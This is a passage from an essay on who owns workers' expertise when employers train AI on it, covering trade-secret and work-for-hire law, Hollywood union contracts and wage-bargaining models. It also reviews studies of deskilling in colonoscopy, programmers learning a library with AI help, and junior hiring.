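In *Working Knowledge* (2009), the legal historian Catherine Fisk traces how American employers gained control of what their employees knew and invented between 1800 and 1930. Early in that period, judges tended to see know-how as part of a skilled person. Artisans carried techniques from shop to shop. An employee who invented something usually owned the patent, although the employer might have a "shop right" to use the invention without paying.

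Employers gained rights to workers' knowledge and creations through trade secret, copyright and patent law. In 1868 the highest court in Massachusetts protected a secret process for making cloth from jute, after a machinist who had promised in writing to keep it secret joined a competing venture. Later courts increasingly held that employment itself created a duty of secrecy, even without a written promise. In 1909 Congress wrote into copyright law that the employer is the "author" of a work made for hire. In 1924 the Supreme Court held that a spring manufacturer owned the machinery that a man named Peck had invented, because the company had hired him to invent it.

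These changes overlapped with Taylor's career. While his planning rooms gave companies a written record of how to do the work, the courts were giving companies stronger rights over such records. Fisk's history also shows that employers in 1830 paid wages but owned much less of what their workers knew. This weakens a common argument for the present rules, that employers own what workers produce simply because they pay wages.

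### Where AI training strains the old line

Suppose the support agent's company records her chats for three years and trains an assistant on them. When she leaves, the general-skill rule lets her keep her habit of asking questions first. But the assistant has the habit too, and the company may treat the assistant's weights as a trade secret. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* points out that workers' methods used to leave with them, in memory and personal notes, but now stay by default once they are part of an assistant that the organization controls.

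If she wrote prompts for the assistant, it is harder to separate what belongs to the company from what belongs to her. A prompt that tells it to ask first about recent software updates might be a company procedure or her own way of working. She could probably write a similar one for her next employer, but her old employer might accuse her of taking a trade secret.

Copyright law does little to settle who owns recordings of people's work. Cullen and colleagues note that Congress designed the work-for-hire rule for products such as reports and designs, not for the traces people leave while making them. A series of mouse clicks is probably not a creative work, so neither the worker nor the company would own a copyright in it. In practice the company controls the recording because it holds the file. American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over such data, and state privacy laws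 often exclude data that people create at work. California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, but a right to see or delete personal data does not give them ownership of what a model learned from it.

De Stefano, in *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*, argues that an employer who records work this way gets two products for one wage, the worker's current output and material for automating the job later. He repeats a Guardian story about an academic editor who corrected the work of new "assistant editors" and later discovered that they were an AI system. Her fee went down, although she said correcting the system could take longer than editing from scratch.

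"Wage theft" seems a fair description of the editor's case, because the employer hid what she was doing and paid her less for it. It is less convincing as a general description, because employers usually pay for time, as Braverman stressed, and may ask for different work during that time, including teaching. De Stefano's better point is that workers have very little power to refuse. In Canada, an employee can claim constructive dismissal if the employer changes her job so much that it effectively dismisses her, but the change is hard to prove if her title, hours and salary stay the same. In the United States, most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so someone who declines to be recorded, as Meta's employees tried to, takes a serious risk unless another law protects her.

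German employees have a stronger position if they have elected a works council, the body that represents them within a company. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council could therefore demand limits on a screen-recording program, such as a ban on training AI on the recordings or a deadline for deleting them. Since 2021, it has also been easier for councils to bring in an outside expert to assess AI.

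But this right depends on monitoring, and it does not give workers ownership. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg ruled against a works council that wanted to stop employees from using ChatGPT, partly because the employees used private accounts that the employer could not see into. The same reasoning might leave a council with no say over AI training that the employer could not use to monitor workers.

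### What the writers and actors won

A studio that hires a screenwriter normally owns the script, under the same copyright rule that applies to other employees. But over decades, the screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, has bargained for rights that copyright law does not give them. For instance, the guild decides disputes over who gets credit for a film, and credit affects later payments.

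The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on AI. Under the agreement, AI cannot count as a writer, and what it generates does not count as source material. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft, she gets the same pay and credit as if she had started without one. Without this rule, the studio could quickly generate a poor script and pay her the lower rate for a rewrite.

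Studios must also disclose when material they give writers contains AI-generated text. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require her to. The guild can ask each studio to meet at least twice a year to discuss its use of AI, although the studio may insist on confidentiality.

The Writers Guild won neither a ban on training AI models on its members' scripts nor payment for such training. The two sides left the question open, and the guild reserved the right to argue that such training violates the agreement or the law. A studio that owns a script can therefore try to license it to an AI developer, and a writer who objects would have to show that the agreement or the law forbids it.

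Copyright ownership also determines who can sue. In December 2024 the Writers Guild of America urged the major studios to take legal action against AI companies that had trained on films and television shows without permission, because the studios held most of the copyrights. The guild's 2023 agreement with the studios ran until May 1, 2026, so it could bargain over training again within three years, while a studio's copyright in a script written for hire lasts 95 years from publication.

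Actors worried about studios making digital replicas of them. *AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025) recounts how a background actor, after a few days of filming, had to report to a trailer full of cameras and look scared, then surprised. The studio made a digital replica of her body without telling her whether or how it would use the replica. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and, according to Cullen and colleagues, won contract language that bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

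Consent is easier to enforce for an actor's face than for a writer's style of dialogue, because an actor can recognize her own replica on a screen, while a writer can seldom prove that a model learned a joke's rhythm from her. Hollywood is also unusually unionized. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to unions, and most of the others would have to bargain over their data individually.

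### What workers do when they learn about training

Many employees do not know there is anything to bargain over. For the 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*, Cullen and colleagues surveyed workers before showing anyone their videos, and fewer than one in ten correctly answered three questions about how much AI development depends on human work.

Workers whose video mentioned training AI on staff records said they were less willing to share their expertise. An average of five measures of unwillingness, such as refusing to document one's work in detail or to record a demonstration, rose by 35 percent. Workers were only stating intentions, which they did not have to act on. Signs that they would also work more slowly or avoid monitored channels were not statistically significant.

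A March 2026 version has better evidence because it offered participants money. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes a study of 971 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The researchers offered them $10 for permission to use their past survey answers. Among those who saw a video on AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. The video mentioned that their own survey answers could train AI, which may help explain the large effect. In the 2025 draft, which offered no payment, a similar video reduced permission by only about 3 percent. Selling survey answers is very different from letting an employer record one's job, and some people may have refused for privacy reasons.

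The 2025 draft also reports which policies people supported after watching the training video. In the draft's chart, 64 percent supported letting each worker own and sell their work data, although the text gives the figure as about 70 percent. About 46 percent supported joint ownership by workers in the same role, and about the same share supported a ban on using work data for AI. Most people would not accept a pay cut for any policy they liked. Only people who had just watched the video answered, so workers in general may care less.

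### Two workers and one AI system

Cullen and colleagues argue that the most popular of these policies can leave workers worse off than no AI at all. For example, suppose two workers each produce 10 a month and bargain separately with the firm. If a worker and the firm fail to agree, the worker earns nothing and the firm gets nothing from that job. Both sides have equal bargaining power, so they split the 10 evenly and the wage is 5.

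The firm now trains an AI system on records of their work. The system can produce 6 in either job, and one worker's records are enough to train it. If the firm fails to agree with a worker, it still gets 6 from the system. The two sides therefore bargain only over the 4 that the worker adds:

wage = ½ × (10 − 6) = 2

Both workers still have their jobs and together produce 20, as before. Each wage has fallen from 5 to 2, so the firm now keeps 16 instead of 10. The firm gains because it could use the AI if a worker left, even though the AI has not produced anything.

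Suppose a new law gives each worker ownership of her records and requires the firm to delete them if she leaves. If the first worker asks for higher pay, the firm can reply that the second worker's records would train the same system, and it can give the second worker the same answer. Losing either set alone would cost the firm nothing, so it will pay neither worker for hers. Each wage stays at 2, although the two sets together are worth 6 a month to the firm.

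If the workers bargain together and own the records jointly, the firm has no workers and no system without an agreement. The full 20 that the two workers produce depends on that agreement, so the firm gets half and the workers again get 5 each.

Two changes to the example show what matters most. In the first, the workers know different things, and each one's records add 3 to what the system can produce. If one worker withdraws her records, the firm's system produces only 3, so she and the firm bargain over 7 and her wage is 3.50. In the second, either worker's records can train a system that produces 12. That system outperforms the workers, so joint ownership gives them more than they earned before AI.

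| Who owns the records | System makes 6, either worker's records are enough | System makes 6, each worker's records add 3 | System makes 12, either worker's records are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The firm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 2 | 3.50 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The amounts are each worker's wage after the system has learned. Individual ownership is worth little unless a worker knows something her colleagues do not. A company with thousands of support agents who do the same job well could refuse to deal with almost any one of them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) extends the case for joint bargaining beyond the workplace to people who supply information to AI companies.

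Workers who expect the lower wage may hold back what they know before the system learns it. But in the main example, holding back helps only if both workers do it. If one reveals everything, the system can produce 6, and the other gains nothing by keeping quiet. The Midvale machinists' agreement on pace had the same weakness. Cullen and colleagues show that everyone, including the firm, can end up worse off if workers can withhold knowledge at no loss to themselves and every worker's records make a difference. The firm loses output while workers hold back and ends up with a system that has learned nothing.

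### What the example leaves out

Cullen and colleagues' proof that individual ownership leaves every worker worse off overall assumes at least three workers with identical skills and interchangeable data, but the example has only two. With two workers, the firm has a reason to pay extra at first, because a second set of records lets it bargain harder with the first worker later. If the periods before and after training count equally, each worker in their model earns 6.50 before training and 2 afterward. The total of 8.50 is still less than the 10 each would have earned over both periods without AI.

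The model also has only one employer. If another firm would pay a worker 4, the worker would not stay for 2, so competition for staff would protect some of the wage. This protection would weaken if rival firms had similar systems.

A more serious problem for joint ownership is the assumption that the system can do nothing without these workers' records. This was a reasonable simplification for support agents in 2020, but general models can now do much of the work in many jobs without any company's files. Suppose a purchased model can produce 4 in each job. If talks with the union fail, the firm can still make 8, so the two sides divide only the remaining 12. Each worker gets 3, even though the workers control all their data. Joint ownership restores the bargaining power that comes from what these workers know, but not the power they lose because AI developers have already learned part of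 the job elsewhere.

Cullen and colleagues also assume that the firm loses a worker's data when talks fail. A firm can realistically delete files, but it can rarely remove one worker's data from a trained model, so workers might need the right to make the firm retire the whole model. The authors acknowledge that the best agent's data may be worth far more than a novice's, that a union would have to decide how to divide the money, and that workers create the data with the company's equipment and information.

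### Paying a worker to train a replacement

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about wages. In its model, a worker who trains the AI that will replace her earns more and is better off than she would be without it. The model builds on an older theory in which a firm can't watch workers all the time, so it pays them enough that they fear losing the job.

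That threat becomes weaker when good work also ends the job. Suppose that effort costs a worker 1 a month, and that a worker who does nothing has roughly an even chance each month of getting caught and fired. In a simplified form of the model, the firm has to make the job worth at least

V = c / (λ − μ)

Here V is how much better off the worker is with the job than without it, c is the cost of effort, λ is the rate at which the firm catches people who do nothing, and μ is the rate at which a cooperative worker finishes training the system. Without AI, μ is zero and V is 1/0.5, or 2. If a cooperative worker finishes training the system at a rate of 0.25 a month, V rises to 1/0.25, or 4. Working honestly then lowers her risk of losing the job by only half as much, so the job has to be worth twice as much to her.

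Her third option is to work well but keep the system from learning, for example by leaving exceptions unlabeled or dealing with customers by phone. In the model, she will do this if the system learns faster than the firm can detect obstruction. The firm may therefore train the system more slowly than the technology allows. If training is very fast, the higher wage may even cost more than the job is worth. The firm then hires nobody, and the system never learns.

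A bonus for finishing the training would solve this. If the firm promises her 2, the value of her job without AI, she no longer loses by finishing early, and the firm can pay her normal wage and train the system as fast as possible. But it is hard to make her believe the promise, because once the system works, the firm gains by denying that her cooperation completed it. With thousands of people contributing recordings, that denial might be true.

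The two models differ mainly in when the firm and the worker set her pay. Gans and Landry have them set it before the system learns, while the firm still needs her help. Cullen and colleagues focus on the bargain afterward, when the firm needs her less. Gans and Landry note that both could happen at the same company, with wages rising during training and then falling for workers who remain. They also object that Cullen and colleagues treat withholding knowledge as lost output. The workers in that survey most often said they would talk off the record or write less detailed notes, neither of which has to slow the work.

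The premium exists only if the firm needs workers' cooperation. The support company already had its agents' chats, so it had no reason to pay them more for teaching the assistant. Gans and Landry's result applies better to jobs in which workers can withhold the important part of what they know. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) also finds that a worker training an AI version of herself may hold back to protect her wage, accepting worse output and more effort.

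### Ajunwa's three remedies

Ajunwa calls the data that employers take from workers "captured capital," meaning that it is collected coercively and used to automate work and displace people. Her examples include the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The emails became public in 2003 during the investigation, and developers used them to teach systems such as Apple's Siri how people talk to each other. She proposes three remedies.

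One option is to treat workers' data as an investment in the automated workplace, which would entitle them to part of the gains. The payment would not depend on what the firm would lose without one person's data, so this avoids the problem that each worker's data is worthless when sold individually. But someone would have to define the gains. In the main example, the firm's profit rises by 6 but its output doesn't rise. Half of the extra profit would give each worker 1.50, while any share of the extra output would give them nothing.

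Another remedy is a licensing system in which workers choose whether to let firms use their data. This respects workers' refusal better than the other two remedies, and it would suit a specialist with rare knowledge. For ordinary workers who license separately, it has the weakness that Cullen and colleagues identify. No single Enron email was worth much to a developer who had hundreds of thousands. Ajunwa acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that American law mostly values property individually, while workers' data may be worth most in bulk.

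Her third remedy would require firms that automate with workers' data to pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. Nobody would need to trace a worker's correction through five versions of a model, and people who lost their jobs would receive money even if the system had learned from someone else. But the fund would give workers no say over what a firm records or how it uses the result.

Ajunwa chooses not to calculate how much each worker should get. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, makes a similar but broader case and recommends laws against "expertise theft" to support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. Workers already own their capabilities under the general-skill rule, so such laws would change little unless they also covered the copies of those capabilities in AI systems.

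### The case for employer ownership

Employers have a good claim to these systems because they pay for them, and because the systems contain client information and procedures that many people developed together. A customer who explained her debts to a bank did not agree to let a departing employee take that conversation elsewhere. She also needs one company to be responsible if an AI assistant gives her bad advice.

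Divided ownership could also stop useful systems from being built. If 5,000 support agents each had a veto, a company might spend more on permissions than the AI assistant was worth. Joint ownership would reduce 5,000 negotiations to one, but a union that mainly represented experienced agents could still refuse a tool that helped newcomers.

Many workers accept the employer's claim. Among those in the 2025 survey who had not heard about AI training, half agreed that paying for work entitles an employer to the results, including recordings of how people did it, and only 14 percent disagreed. The training video nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from only 6 percent.

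This case is strongest for client information, company procedures and control of the running system. It is weaker as a reason for the firm to keep all the gains, because in the two-worker example the firm earned 6 more without producing anything extra. Tholen (2026) argues in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI's effect on graduates' jobs depends on who collects the returns as well as on what the technology can do.

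An employer can own a system and still pay the people who teach it. The spring manufacturer that won in the Supreme Court in 1924 had promised Peck $300 a month, a bonus if he finished the machinery within four months, and $10 for each percent by which the machinery reduced direct labor costs. The company owned the invention, but the contract tied part of Peck's pay to how well it worked. The workers whose labor it saved were not parties to that contract.

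## Whether skill survives: endoscopists and programmers

A contract like Peck's can settle who owns a system and who gets paid for it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can still do the work without the system. Experts may lose their skills, and newcomers may never acquire them. The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, and the clearest experiment on newcomers involves programmers.

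In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. In one randomized trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

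### A drop in detection in Poland

In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced AI detection software. They were part of a trial that automatically switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in 145.

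The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had probably begun to look less carefully, since three months seems too short to erase that much skill. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance when the software is on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep searching that way when it is off.

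The drop could have other explanations, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out a heavier workload as a cause. The same doctors performed 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

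The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy after the change (0.063) as before it (0.062). These were too rare for the study to show whether the doctors had become worse at finding them. The main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, which take more concentration to spot, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that any loss might be larger for these.

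The researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. But if they are right, some earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefits. Many trials compare doctors' work with AI to the same doctors' work without it. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, the measured difference will be larger than the software's actual benefit.

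### No lasting loss in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Together they carried out 5,013 procedures for the study between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

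We can compare the two studies using odds ratios. The odds of finding something are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it. The odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds, so a ratio below 1 means doctors found less after using AI.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
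| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unassisted procedures before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| What counts as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate rose mainly because those who already found the most polyps performed most of the procedures in the last phase. If each doctor had repeated his or her earlier rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8 percent, almost exactly what it was. The statistical model accounts for such differences between doctors, which is why its odds ratio is so close to 1.

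The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. It also overlaps with the Polish interval between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true loss in that range would fit both studies. Pedersen and colleagues had planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group, but the inexperienced doctors completed only 476 in the last phase. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors contributed 25 or fewer.

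The measures differ too. Laboratories have to confirm an adenoma, whereas the Norwegian doctors estimated each polyp's size themselves by comparing it with an instrument. Their measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it would have missed any decline in finding these. Larger polyps matter more for preventing cancer, so the Norwegian result is reassuring where a loss of skill would do the most harm.

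The most important difference may be when each team tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That fits the idea that AI changed the Polish doctors' attention more than their ability. But even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would need their unassisted skill as soon as the software failed, before they had time to recover it.

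The experienced Norwegians may also not have relied much on the software. They found polyps in 26.7 percent of procedures while using it, slightly less often than before, and some doctors in the trial disliked its warning sound. Doctors who ignored the software would be unlikely to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, rising from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, but they were also gaining experience throughout, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

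A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. Over three years, doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after their hospital introduced AI, and the doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply have improved with time. Sánchez concluded in October 2026 that research had not yet established how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

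### Doctors who trained with the software

Doctors who learn with AI from the start have no earlier skill to lose, but they may be unable to work without it afterward. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of six new endoscopists at one Polish center. Three had trained with detection software and three without it, and all had performed at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. The study covered each doctor's first 1,000 procedures after training, all done without AI.

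The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and sessile lesions in 12.5 percent, compared with 30.3 percent and 7.1 percent for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to inspect the intestine thoroughly because the software alerted them so often. Even false alarms may have helped, because a trainee has to look closely at a fold to decide that it is harmless.

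This contradicts the view that people who learn with AI can't manage without it, but the evidence is weak. The study includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who weren't randomly assigned to their training. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The doctors also had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of the doctors' adenoma detection rates during training. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors did better with the software but kept no measurable advantage after it was removed.

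### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python programming library. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it waits for data. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

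The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either difference is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result doesn't favor its commercial interests. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

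The groups differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for programmers with AI. Trio shows a warning when a programmer forgets to write "await" before certain functions, because without it the function never runs. Working out what the warning means teaches a programmer how Trio schedules tasks, which the quiz tested, but a programmer whose assistant includes "await" from the start never sees the warning.

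AI did not have the same effect on everyone. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who used it into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
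| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but didn't noticeably improve scores, so thinking about the code probably mattered more than typing it. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or skilled, and might have scored well anyway. The experiment shows that having the assistant reduced learning on average, but it doesn't show that telling everyone to ask about concepts would prevent the loss.

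The study is also weaker evidence about beginners than it may appear. The participants were new to the Trio library and Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows what they remembered a month later. The researchers paid everyone a flat $150 and asked them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn the library properly. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke questioned readers who treated the paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber, and the paper certainly does not show that it makes them slower.

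Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write and test code on their own, because the user has less to think about. People using the chat assistant in their experiment at least had to put their questions into words, and some spent several minutes on one question. The prediction is plausible and matters more now that agents do much of the coding, but the experiment did not test it.

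Research on other tasks gives some support to the main finding. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning in high school mathematics. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but the consultants could no longer do it once they lost access to AI. The support agents who stayed fast during outages are a counterexample, though they had practiced for months and received no help in many chats.

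### Whether firms still hire beginners

A junior worker who never gets hired can't learn from the job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) reviews the early evidence. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. In a study separate from their work on support agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other researchers have reported similar patterns in Britain, and fewer vacancies for entry-level office jobs in exposed occupations.

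Both percentages describe a gap between groups, so a firm can fall 9 percent behind others by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. The researchers controlled for several other economic trends, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring.

Some studies had different results. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the study's data were not detailed enough. De Souza found that AI in Brazil seemed to displace young workers in administrative jobs but help those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed many people's tasks but had little measurable effect on their earnings. On balance, the evidence suggests that beginners' job prospects are worsening in some office jobs exposed to AI, but it doesn't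 show a general collapse in junior hiring. The two main estimates also date from 2025, when firms were using weaker systems.

### When machines do the apprentice's work

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Spain, argues that automation can damage skill even if every beginner finds a job. In many professions, beginners do routine work for an expert in exchange for training, and they learn by watching how the expert uses that work. Junior bankers, for example, accept very long hours partly to learn from the best.

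Beginners have little besides their labor to offer in exchange for training. Most have little money, and borrowing is hard because a bank can't seize know-how if they fail to repay a loan. In Ide's model, enough beginners would work for the best experts without wages, but they can't also pay the experts to train them. Once a machine does the routine work better, the expert has little reason to keep as many beginners. The expert gains from the machine but doesn't bear the full loss from the reduced training.

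Suppose the best tax lawyer in a city takes on four juniors a year. Software then does half of their work, so she takes on only two. The other two find jobs with an average lawyer and learn average methods, which they later pass on to their own juniors. All four have jobs and plenty of practice, but fewer people have learned from the best lawyer.

In the model, each project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I beginners to do the rest. A beginner then becomes exactly as skilled as the expert he or she worked for. Over the long run, output grows in each period by a factor of

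(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when a few experts are far better than the others. If machines take over a further Δ tasks, the factor falls to (N − I − Δ)^θ, because each top expert passes on know-how to fewer people.

Ide illustrates this with an expert who needs 1.7 beginners before the change and 1.2 after it, with θ at 0.5 and machines twice as productive as beginners. Output immediately rises by 68 percent, partly because other experts can start projects with the beginners whom top experts no longer hire. But growth falls from about 30 percent per period to about 10 percent. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without it. That is about 30 years if a period lasts ten years, as the example's discount rate suggests. These numbers are only an illustration, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much people value the future.

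AEI, a Washington think tank, reports Ide's estimate that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would reduce long-run US growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. After 50 years, that would leave output about 2.5 percent lower, before counting the immediate gains from automation.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that beginners acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert. There is good evidence that such contact helps. At one large company, Emanuel and colleagues found that younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. But firms can now record much of what experts do, and the support assistant spread good agents' habits to people who had never worked beside them. If recordings and AI systems can convey enough of what an expert knows, losing the chance to work beside one matters less.

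Ide also initially assumes that each expert can manage only a fixed amount of work. If AI frees the tax lawyer to run three times as many cases, she may need six juniors instead of four, even though each case needs fewer of them. Growth would then speed up. Ide considers this possible but thinks the early hiring evidence fits a loss of good training places better. Nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners go. Reports that more graduates are joining smaller, less prestigious firms fit the theory but are only anecdotal.

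### Whether AI can be the teacher

The trainee endoscopists are the most encouraging evidence that AI can teach, and the programmers who asked good questions suggest how it might. An AI tutor could also reach people the best experts would never have hired. A junior in a small town could get a difficult tax rule explained at midnight, without worrying about wasting a partner's time.

However, the endoscopists also had human teachers. The software marked suspicious spots during hundreds of supervised procedures, but supervisors were there to teach the rest of the job. The endoscopists' results support adding AI to an apprenticeship more than replacing one. The programmers had been asked to hurry, as junior employees often are, and eight of them gave their assistant most or all of the work even though it could explain its code.

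An employer could reasonably give beginners extra time for tasks that teach them something, and ask them to explain the AI's answer before they submit it. The two programmers who had AI write their code and then questioned it took about four and a half minutes longer than the four who had it write everything and stopped there, and scored more than twice as high. A sample of two proves little, but an employer could easily test the method. The employer would have to count the extra minutes as training, because a manager who looked only at speed would prefer the faster four.

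### Which skills people can afford to lose

Some loss of skill may also be sensible. In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish "skill reallocation" from harmful deskilling. If software reliably detects polyps, a doctor can put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing hidden parts of the intestine or deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this to using a calculator. They argue that the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, degraded or misleading.

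This is a fair objection to treating every lost skill as damage. But the Polish study gives no sign that doctors used their attention better elsewhere. On days without AI, the doctors found fewer adenomas overall and no increase in advanced adenomas. Polyp detection also differs from arithmetic, because calculators almost never make mistakes and a rough estimate will catch most typing errors. If the software misses a polyp, nothing on the screen shows the miss, and only someone who is still searching can find it.

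Programmers can probably forget some details without much harm. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily correct mistakes in syntax. They tested reading code, understanding concepts and debugging instead, so the loss they measured was in skills they thought people would need to check an AI's work.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. Both are practical, and a hospital that measures only assisted work would have no way to notice a drop like the one in Poland. But if the software finds adenomas that doctors miss, patients treated during this practice may be worse off. Simulated procedures would avoid that risk, though the hospital would have to pay doctors for hours in which they treat nobody.

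## What people need in order to correct an AI system later

An endoscopist who spots a polyp that the detection software missed can remove it, but the software will still miss the next one like it. To correct the software, someone has to notice the error, use a standard independent of the software to show that it is an error, find its source, and have the authority to change the model or the rubric behind it.

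### From a missed polyp to a better model

| Step | In the case of the missed polyp | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The doctor searches a fold where the software drew no box | Practitioner skill |
| Show that it is an error | A laboratory examines the tissue and confirms an adenoma | Practitioner skill and a test that doesn't depend on the software |
| Find the source | Engineers look for a blurred image, a badly set alarm threshold or a lack of similar growths in the training data | Practitioner skill and access to the model and its data |
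| Change the system | The manufacturer adds examples, retrains the model and tests it again | The owner's access and authority, with practitioners to judge the result |

A hospital can take the first two steps by itself but usually not the third, because a missed polyp looks the same to the doctor whatever caused the miss. The manufacturer can change every number in the model, but it needs practitioners to tell it which changes are improvements, just as Digital needed configuration experts to keep XCON's rules correct.

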